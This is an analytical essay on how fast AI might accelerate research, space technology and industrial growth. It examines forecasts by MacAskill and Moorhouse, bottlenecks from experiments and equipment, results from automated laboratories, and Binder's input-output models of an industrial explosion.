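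Mathematics is close to the ideal subject for AI. It needs no physical experiments, and a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can try a thousand approaches in parallel and easily discard the failures. AI research is a little harder to speed up, because its experiments need scarce chips and can take days. Particle physics is much harder, because physicists may have to wait decades for a machine that can test their ideas. AI's results in mathematics are good evidence that it can do the thinking in theoretical physics, but we can't infer much from them about how long it would take to confirm a theory or use a discovery to build a spacecraft.

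### What an average hides

For Altman's purposes, the argument is weakest where it moves from all of technology to one field. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict an average speed-up. Suppose technology consisted of ten equally important fields. If nine advanced 11 times as fast as before and the tenth didn't speed up at all, the average speed-up would still be ten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect high-energy physics to speed up less than most fields. They point out that their forecast of a century of progress in a decade could come true in full even with no progress in medicine or high-energy particle physics, as long as subjects such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough.

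The gap is even wider because the $A$ in their equation measures productivity, which a finished theory of particles would not raise unless engineers found a use for it. A decade of better software, materials and medicines could raise $A$ by a factor of 3.5 without producing either achievement in Altman's sentence.

Averages across fields also change when some fields improve faster than others, because the fast ones can become a smaller share of the economy. In 1900 farming employed a large share of American workers. It then became so productive that it shrank to less than 1% of the economy, and further improvements to farming now add little to the economy as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this complication in a note. If AI makes software and design almost free, the slow, physical fields could make up most of what is left to improve.

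Space technology is probably closer to the average than particle physics is. Engineers already know the relevant laws of physics and can simulate much of a spacecraft's behaviour, but they still have to build and test the spacecraft. The forecast therefore supports the part of Altman's sentence about space more than the part about physics.

### Weak links

Some economists doubt that even the average would rise so much. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who worked with Bloom on the estimates of research productivity, and several colleagues have argued that growth depends heavily on its weak links, the essential tasks that are hard to improve. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, sets out the idea, which resembles Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy.

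The objection applies to research as well, because research takes equipment and physical work in addition to thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into cognitive work $C$ and physical work and equipment $P$:

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

The exponents are based on labour's share of American spending on research and development, which is about 70%. If $P$ stays fixed, cognitive work $C$ must rise by a factor of $620^{1/0.7}$, or nearly 10,000, to increase $S$ 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt 10,000 as their cautious estimate of the increase needed, and the increase in their conservative case is a thousand times larger.

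This formula assumes away much of the weak-link problem, however. It implies that enough thinking can compensate for any shortage of equipment, so that a sufficiently large number of brilliant physicists could replace a collider. Another common formula makes the two kinds of input harder to substitute:

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.7}{C} + \dfrac{0.3}{P}}$$

If both inputs start at 1, so does research effort. But now $S$ can never exceed $P / 0.3$, however large $C$ becomes. With the same laboratories and equipment, unlimited thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold, and with $\lambda$ at 0.75, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast. A 620-fold increase in $S$ would require at least 186 times as much physical work and equipment.

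The two formulas start from the same 70:30 split but give very different answers. Which is closer to the truth depends on how easily thought can replace physical work, and nobody has a good estimate of that for research as a whole. It must also vary by field. Mathematicians need almost no equipment, so the first formula may be too pessimistic for them, while even the second may be too optimistic for experimental particle physics.

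MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful ones and analysing every result. They add that AI researchers could reuse old data and, in fields such as materials science and robotics, could often run simulations instead of experiments. People would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, at first with human workers directed by AI and later with robots, so $P$ in the second formula would grow too.

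Davidson and colleagues offer a related answer, a model in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore about how long the last few tasks take to automate. Office work might take months, while heavy construction depends on robots that companies have yet to build in large numbers.

A note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a less favourable case suggested by the economist Philip Trammell. In this case, researchers do the work that can run in parallel first, and more and more of what remains has to be done one step at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this by making the speed of progress depend on the logarithm of research effort. Even a ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast.

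That is just above the target of ten, but progress reaches this speed only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year throughout, the average speed-up is about sevenfold, so the decade contains about 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear when they include it.

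They still consider a century in a decade more likely than not. That seems reasonable for technology as a whole if robots arrive soon after AI researchers do, but too confident if robots take much longer. In either case, fields that rely on large machines will probably advance more slowly than average.

### When AI might automate research

Forecasts made in late 2026 of when this will begin range from a few months away to well over a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026) is at the early end with *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. He takes METR's results to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement could be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

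The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts earlier on 10 November. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the contributors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI progress a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

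The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that the results in mathematics were a major reason he changed his mind. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is much less persuaded. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

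These forecasts aren't all about the same event. An AI that could replace the best AI researchers could not necessarily replace experimental physicists or rocket engineers, whose work involves equipment and long practical experience. Much of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and Erdil's may come from different views on how quickly success in one kind of work would lead to success in the others.

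If AI equalled all human researchers at the start of 2028, MacAskill and Moorhouse's fast decade would run until the end of 2037, or later if new research takes a few years to affect technology. By the end of 2035, the world might have had several decades' worth of extra progress, mostly in the fields easiest to speed up. Using Erdil's median date instead, the fast decade would start about five years after Altman's deadline.

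## Experiments as a limit on speed

An AI that could do all the thinking in research would still have to wait for experimental results. How much it could shorten the wait depends on what causes the delay.

Sometimes an experiment is slow because the process under study is slow, such as cells dividing or a seal ageing for five years before it cracks. Researchers can often get an answer sooner by speeding the process up. Chip makers, for example, run sample chips at about 125°C for six weeks to find faults that would take years to appear in normal use. An AI could look for many more shortcuts like this, but somebody has to check each one against parts that have aged normally, because heat and age don't always cause the same faults.

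Other experiments need apparatus that doesn't exist yet, such as the next colliders. Researchers occasionally find a way to do without it. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling graphite with sticky tape. Otherwise, AI can speed up the design, but builders still have to make the apparatus.

Trials also take a long time when each depends on the one before. Intelligence helps most directly here, because a researcher who learns more from each trial needs fewer of them. The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. Before building another, they tested up to 200 small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel over a couple of months, and their next glider flew well.

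Finally, some experiments need permission, and AI might shorten the wait by inventing better products. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure the benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that worked three times as well would need about a ninth as many.

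### How well thought can replace experiments

Both of the earlier formulas for research effort $S$ are special cases of a more general one. With thought as $C$ and experiment as $E$, it is

$$S = \left(0.7\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.3\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thought, researchers trying to keep costs down will cut their ratio of experiments to thought by about $\sigma$%. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula sets $\sigma$ at 1, while the alternative sets it at 0.5, which makes experiments harder to replace.

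When $\sigma$ is below 1, thought and experiment complement each other, so adding more of one helps less and less unless the other also increases. Amodei gives the example of an air force that hires more pilots after it has run out of planes.

Suppose thought rises 1,000-fold while experiments stay fixed at 1. With $\sigma$ at 0.75, the result is

$$S = \left(0.7 \times 1000^{-1/3} + 0.3\right)^{-3} = 0.37^{-3} \approx 20$$

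With $\sigma$ at 0.25, it is

$$S = \left(0.7 \times 1000^{-3} + 0.3\right)^{-1/3} \approx 1.5$$

The same increase in thought therefore multiplies research effort by 20 in one case and by only 1.5 in the other. Unlimited thought would raise the first figure to 37 and leave the second at 1.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity $\sigma$ for AI research, where experiments mainly use computing power. They looked at how four AI companies changed their ratio of computing power to staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper compared with wages. One version of the analysis gave 2.58, which would mean that thought can easily replace computing power. The other version counted experiments close in size to the companies' largest models, and these experiments get more expensive as the models grow. It gave about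 zero, which would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

These estimates are too far apart to settle much. They rest on 27 data points and on the assumption that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The value of $\sigma$ matters for the software feedback loop because, if it is below 1 and companies can't add hardware, AI can't improve itself explosively unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a shortage of data to the possible bottlenecks. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is more favourable to an explosion partly because it leaves out the need for experimental computing power.

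Economists have better data on ordinary production. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020) puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, such as machines and buildings, at 0.41 to 0.75. It also reports that most of the economist Devesh Raval's estimates for American manufacturing fall between 0.15 and 0.75. Research differs from factory work, but these figures suggest that labour and equipment usually complement each other in physical work. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) starts from an elasticity of 1 between scientists and computing power.

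| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Research effort after 1,000 times more thought |
|---|---|---|
| About 0 | AI research, counting large experiments (Whitfill and Wu) | 1 |
| 0.15 | Low end for American manufacturing (Raval) | 1.2 |
| 0.41 | Low end for labour and capital (*Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change*) | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | High end of both ranges | 20 |
| 1 | Starting assumption in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 126 |
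| 2.58 | AI research, counting raw computing power (Whitfill and Wu) | About 560 |

The elasticity probably also depends on how long researchers have to adapt. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and AI to find ways around them over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal tests. If so, $\sigma$ is lower over one year than over ten. This makes a forecast with a one-year gap less plausible, since physicists and engineers would have little time to find substitutes for the experiments they lacked.

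### Ways around the limit

Simulation can replace many experiments if it is accurate enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. By some measures, doing the same by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold could save that work because it learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out over about 50 years and kept in a public archive, and there is no comparable archive for machines that mine the Moon.

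Researchers can also choose their trials better, or run more of them at once. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a new seal fails, to within one degree in a range of 1,000. Each test takes a month and shows only whether a seal survives at one temperature. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time halves it, so the engineer has the answer in ten months with ten seals. Testing nine seals at once divides the range into ten, which gives the answer in three months. More generally, with $k$ seals in each round,

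$$\text{rounds} = \frac{\log 1000}{\log (k+1)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. To finish in one round, the engineer would need 999 seals, 37 times as many as the 27 used in the three-month version. Parallel trials save a lot of time at first and then become very expensive. Even a perfect choice of trials can't get the answer in less than a month, unless a simulation is good enough to replace the test.

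### Amodei's limits on intelligence in biology

Amodei, who worked in biology before moving to AI, lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world
- a lack of data
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them unpredictable
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

The first three are the main obstacles in biology, and human constraints become important once trials on people begin. Amodei's example of a lack of data is particle physics. He doubts that even superintelligent physicists would do drastically better than human ones, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

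He is optimistic about biology because of how discoveries happen there. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

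For these reasons, Amodei thinks AI could make biology at least ten times as fast. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the two rates are similar. Experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time, and researchers need at least a few attempts to learn what they can't work out by reasoning. Those attempts would fit into ten years but might not fit into one.

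This is one of the strongest arguments against the causal reading of Altman's sentence, because Amodei expects enormous progress. It is still a guess, since he doesn't say how many attempts a typical project needs, and an AI much smarter than any person might find shortcuts he hasn't thought of. He estimates that a very effective new drug would take about a year from start to finish. Space hardware would have to be ready just as quickly, although it takes longer to build.

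### What automated laboratories have done

AI can already take over some of this work. In late 2025 OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, asked GPT-5 to improve a method of cloning, in which biologists put DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria copy it. The model proposed changes, scientists tried them in the laboratory, and the model used the results to propose more. After several rounds the method was 79 times as efficient, according to OpenAI.

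Robots did most of the manual work in a larger project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's machines prepared them, measured the output and returned the data. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making one fluorescent protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had achieved that earlier result, told Scientific American that this was "a pretty big deal".

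People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures, and Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving AI all the credit. The number of rounds is more informative than the number of mixtures. Once GPT-5 had access to a computer and the relevant papers, it beat the record in three rounds over two months, or about 20 days per round. Scientists can measure these reactions on the day they run them, so most of that time must have been spent on other things. Better automation could probably make each round much shorter.

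AI has made some of its clearest gains in choosing what to test. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and biologists look for new proteins, called binders, that do the same. Early attempts to design binders by computer involved testing 10,000 to 100,000 designs in the laboratory. Newer software reduced this to tens or hundreds, but experts still had to run it.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its own models design proteins that bind to chosen targets. People chose 16 target proteins, wrote a protocol of about 16,000 words and provided up to $50,000 of computing power for each run. Claude then worked for 24 to 48 hours, deciding which part of each target to aim for, which design tools to use and which 30 designs to submit. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. One target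 gave no usable data. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound, and 14 of the targets had at least one successful design. On a target from a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of the competition's 245.

In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 a harder task, designing the shapes of binders using only reasoning and ordinary programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five targets. Specialised biology models still supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and picked which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 bound, or about 11%. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that this is below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool, though the comparison is rough because the targets differed. GPT-6 did better when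 it started from existing proteins. It redesigned 182 sequences for the parts of small antibodies that grip their targets, and 128 bound.

An 11% success rate adds expense but hardly any delay when many designs can be tested at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of success, testing 20 together gives a 90% chance that at least one works, since $1 - 0.89^{20} \approx 0.9$. A rocket that worked 11% of the time would be a much bigger problem, because nobody can cheaply build 20 and launch them together. A binder is also only an early step towards a drug, which must then be tested on animals and people.

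Materials scientists have automated their work in a similar way. In 2025 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described CRESt, a system in which AI models choose recipes and robots make and test the materials. In three months it explored more than 900 chemical combinations and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best result was a fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. People set the goals and worked alongside the system. Ju Li, who led the project, described it as an assistant to researchers, not a replacement for them.

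The number of experiments a laboratory runs can be a misleading measure of its progress, as an earlier materials laboratory showed. In 2023 the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran 353 experiments in 17 days with little human help. Its creators reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The software had analysed many of the results incorrectly.

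### Testing hardware for space

Space engineers can use many of the same methods for small parts and materials. The methods are harder to apply to complete systems because each system is expensive and some tests take years.

Life support is a good example. Suppose settlers want to be 95% sure that a pump has no more than a 5% chance of failing during a three-year stay. If failures happen at random, a pump that only just meets this standard has a 95% chance of surviving each three-year run. Engineers need enough runs without a failure that a worse pump would have been unlikely to pass:

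$$3 \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 175 \text{ pump-years}$$

Testing many units in parallel works for random failures but not for slow ageing. A one-year test of 175 pumps, for example, would miss a tendency to wear out in the second year.

A whole system can also fail in ways that tests of its parts don't reveal. In 2008 NASA installed a urine recycler on the International Space Station to produce drinking water. Crystals of calcium sulphate later clogged it, because astronauts lose bone in weightlessness and their urine contained more calcium than engineers had planned for. A very thorough AI might have predicted this from medical data. But a colony would have many such interactions, and its designers would need long tests to find the ones they had missed.

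The effects on people could take even longer to discover. The Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov spent 437 days in weightlessness on the longest single spaceflight. Nobody has spent more than about three days in the Moon's gravity, which is a sixth of Earth's, or experienced Martian gravity for longer than a few seconds in an aircraft. Doctors could learn something from animals in a rotating spacecraft. But they would have to wait about two decades to find out how a child conceived and raised on Mars fares as an adult.

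Radiation raises a similar problem. Measurements by the Curiosity rover imply that a return trip to Mars, with about 500 days on the surface, would expose each astronaut to roughly one sievert, which exceeds NASA's career limit of 0.6 sieverts. Cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear. Researchers began following atomic bomb survivors in 1950 and were still finding extra cases in this century. Physicists can use an accelerator to give mice a full mission's dose in under an hour, but the same dose spread over years may do different damage.

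Rockets are faster to test, although each flight tends to depend on the last. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed in March 2006, March 2007 and August 2008. On the third flight, the first stage bumped into the second just after they separated. Engineers only had to lengthen the pause before separation, and they already had another rocket, so they reached orbit eight weeks later. AI could often speed up the diagnosis, but it would save less time when the fix required a new engine or a different tank.

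SpaceX flew Starship, its much larger rocket, 11 times between April 2023 and October 2025, about once every three months. To fit 11 flights into one year, the company would have to launch every five weeks, and to learn from each flight it would have to finish any changes before the next. Landing tests on Mars would take much longer to repeat because of the wait between launch windows.

A colony of machines would avoid the slowest of these tests.

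| Test | Main cause of delay | Needed for a human colony | Needed for a machine colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance of life support | Slow wear, unexpected interactions | Yes | No |
| Effects of low gravity on people | Slow changes in the body, growth of children | Yes | No |
| Effects of radiation on people | Cancers that appear decades later | Yes | No |
| Flights of rockets and landers | Each design learns from the last | Yes | Yes, but more failures are acceptable |
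| Endurance of mining and building machines | Wear, dust, extreme temperatures | Yes | Yes |

Radiation damages machines too, but engineers can test a chip in a particle beam in hours. They can also take risks with machines that they couldn't take with people. NASA designed the Mars rover Opportunity to last about 90 days, and it worked for more than 14 years. If it had failed on day 91, the mission would still have been a success. A company could therefore send mining robots before it knew how long they would last, include plenty of spares and learn from the breakdowns.

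Making its own replacements is a harder test for a machine colony. Small errors in a part might do no harm in the first machines built on the Moon but ruin the machines they build. If each generation takes six months to build the next, a fault that first appears in the third generation will not show up until at least a year after the first is finished, however quickly engineers can think.

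## How fast automated factories could multiply

Machines that build machines could start on Earth instead of the Moon, as Altman's robots would. Those robots would run mines and factories and make more robots. Researchers call the possible result an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows rapidly once machines can build more machines without human labour. This could speed up construction and scaling up, the stages of a lag that faster thinking shortens least.

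The supply of workers now limits how fast industry can grow. A company that doubles its machine tools also needs twice as many machinists, and factories can't produce workers the way they produce machines. Binder explains that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of their investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots did all the work, far more of the output could go into expansion.

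### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025), presented as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the manual work but AI directs them. For example, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch their work and advise them.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Better-directed workers would produce twice as much, better-run firms three times as much, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. This is a one-off gain, so it has no doubling time. The estimate also looks optimistic, because the first two factors overlap and ten times the output would take much more equipment and material. Binder's figures imply that running every American plant every hour of the week would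 only roughly double the output of existing equipment.

Robots take over the manual work in the second stage. If the factories together could make everything they contain, no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

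The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. If it costs $100,000, works three shifts a day and is twice as productive as an average manual worker, who earns $40,000 a year, its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require building new factories quickly, which is expensive. They then halve that estimate, assuming AI makes the engineering and management almost free. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

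The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things on an atomic scale. Small machines could multiply faster because they have more surface area for their mass and can take in material more quickly. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest doubling time for machines is days or weeks. But these animals don't have to make steel or computer chips, so their doubling times are weak evidence about how fast an entire industrial economy could copy itself.

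They also expect the industrial explosion to start later than the rapid improvement of AI and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of a good model almost as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build a million robots, even with a perfect design.

### Input-output tables

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays by Binder, bases its estimates on more detailed data, mainly the input-output tables that the American government compiles. These record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict, to within a few percent, how much steel the United States would need in 1950.

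The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

Suppose an economy consists of steel mills and machine shops, which use the same kind of machine. A machine in a mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a shop turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with half in the mills and half in the shops. The mills then make 500 tonnes of steel, the shops turn it into 50 new machines, and the economy grows by 50% in a year. With 60 machines in the mills and 40 in the shops, it would make only 40 new machines and leave 200 tonnes of steel unused. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the fastest possible growth would be 40%.

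Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's annual output. $Ax$ is what the industries use up, such as the steel in a car, and $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment. $B$ records how much equipment and building each industry needs per unit of output, so $gBx$ is the equipment and buildings they must add to grow at rate $g$. The equation assumes that people consume nothing. The Von Neumann growth rate is the value of $g$ at which all the industries can grow together, and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$.

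### About one doubling a year

If labour were free and American factories kept their present hours, $g$ would be 0.61 a year and the economy would double every 14 months. Binder then adds costs and delays one at a time, and the table shows the doubling time in months after each step.

| What the calculation includes | Present hours | Emergency staffing, day and night | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
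| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel twice as costly | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots don't need to sleep but machines still need to cool down and have parts replaced.

Robots add little to the doubling time because they would pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present working hours would rise from 15 months to 25. That is a cut of about 40% in the growth rate by Binder's own calculation, although he writes in a later article that a tenfold increase in cost wouldn't affect growth significantly.

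Mining gets harder as companies use up the best deposits. The average copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, copper miners would need about twice as much equipment per tonne. This hardly slows growth, because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil would run short much sooner than metals.

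Construction delays matter more. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Since materials arrive throughout construction, the average delay is about half the time it takes to build a factory.

A simplified economy with a single industry shows why a delay becomes more important as growth speeds up. If $a$ is the growth rate without any delay and new equipment takes $L$ years to start working, the actual rate $g$ satisfies

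$$g = a e^{-gL}$$

With $a$ at 1 and a delay of one year, $g$ is 0.57 and the economy doubles in about 15 months. If AI makes the equipment ten times as productive, $a$ rises to 10, but growth becomes only about three times as fast unless builders also shorten the delay. With the same one-year delay, $g$ rises to 1.75 and the economy doubles in just under five months, compared with 25 days if there were no delay.

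Consumption has the largest effect in the table. Binder uses a standard economic model of how people weigh spending now against spending later, in which people reinvest a little over half of what they could.

The results don't depend much on using American data. With free labour and current hours, the doubling time ranges from 12 months in France to 21 months in Germany across the 16 rich countries with usable figures. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China, but expects doubling there to be somewhat faster because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

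With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have multiplied more than twice as fast as today's could, because it needed less equipment for each unit of output. Manufacturers have since spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, which makes less sense if robots are cheap. A robot economy could also do without offices, canteens and drivers' cabs, and build machines to last a few years instead of 30. With changes like these but no new inventions, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, before accounting for consumption.

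### Why the first doubling would take longer

All these figures are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, which no real economy has. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from about 5% to 20%.

The steel and machine example shows how much a bad starting mix can slow growth. Suppose the economy starts with 90 machines in the mills and only 10 in the shops. It makes 10 new machines in the first year. If they all go into the shops, it makes 20 in the second year and 40 in the third, which brings the total to 170. The economy doubles only in the fourth year, although with the right mix it would have doubled in less than two years. The next doubling takes less than two years because the mix is right by then.

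Binder also uses a simple model in which investors build an automated sector next to the existing economy. The existing economy produces $Y$ a year and invests a share $s$ of that in the new sector. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate $r$, so its capital $K$ follows

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = rK + sY$$

Starting from nothing, it reaches

$$K(t) = \frac{sY}{r}\left(e^{rt} - 1\right)$$

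Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing one unit a year takes $k$ units of capital, this happens when $K = kY$. Solving for the time gives

$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(1 + \frac{rk}{s}\right)$$

Americans invest about 13% of their output in physical capital such as buildings and equipment. With $s$ at 0.13, $r$ at 0.6 and $k$ at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, and Binder rounds his own result to five. Investing only 0.1% of output would still double the economy in about 12 years, because most of the new sector's growth would soon come from reinvesting its own output. For the first doubling to take one year, $r$ would have to be about 4.7, so the automated sector would double every eight weeks.

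Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries and keeps consumption at or above its present level. Output of metals and machinery doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities take years because power stations need so much equipment. Binder treats energy output as the best measure of the economy's size, since every industry uses energy. Energy output doubles in 4.3 years, and again in another 2.3, if factories run day and night, new equipment takes half a year to start working, and people reinvest half of all output. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

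Binder's timeline begins when machines can do all the work, which may be well after AI can do all the thinking. Companies could save time by building robot factories in advance, but learning to run the factories could slow them down.

A space programme wouldn't have to wait for the whole economy to double. Apollo took only 0.4% of American output at its peak, and a programme of that size could buy most of what it needed from existing factories. But Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive before they become cheap, because investors would at first bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

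### Robots in late 2026

Robots are still far from running a factory without people. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, an AI model that controls robots. Mercedes-Benz had tested it at plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Kecskemét, Hungary, according to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*. Humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the right order. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in the plant tests.

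A 96% success rate is good for one simple job, but a robot that had to complete 20 steps in a row at that rate would finish without a mistake only 44% of the time. Robots can often notice a mistake and try again, though, and they are improving quickly. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions.

Those versions had a lot of room to improve. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a robot with the model from earlier in the year could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but could screw one in only 36% of the time. It picked up objects from a shelf in 76% of attempts and from the floor in 46%.

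General-purpose language models can now control robots too, up to a point. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that already handles movement. Newer models are also much better at adjusting their strategies.

Experts have underestimated this progress. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes choosing tasks he thought the usual methods couldn't handle, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. He expected robots to need a sense of touch, but they learned the tasks within months using only cameras. People first had to demonstrate each task hundreds of times by operating the robots remotely. A factory has thousands of different tasks, so robots will need to learn from far fewer examples to take over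 quickly.

Production of humanoid robots is still tiny. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 in total. Binder's transition model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year. To get there from 100,000, the number would have to double about every six months. Epoch AI considers production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surges. Prices are less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

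Industrial robots don't have to look like people. Companies already install more than half a million of them a year, mostly arms bolted to the floor. They are strong and precise, but engineers usually have to program each movement in advance. If AI could control them as well as a skilled worker could, many existing robots would become much more useful without new hardware.

### A maximum is not a forecast

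The Von Neumann growth rate is an upper limit for a given set of production methods. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

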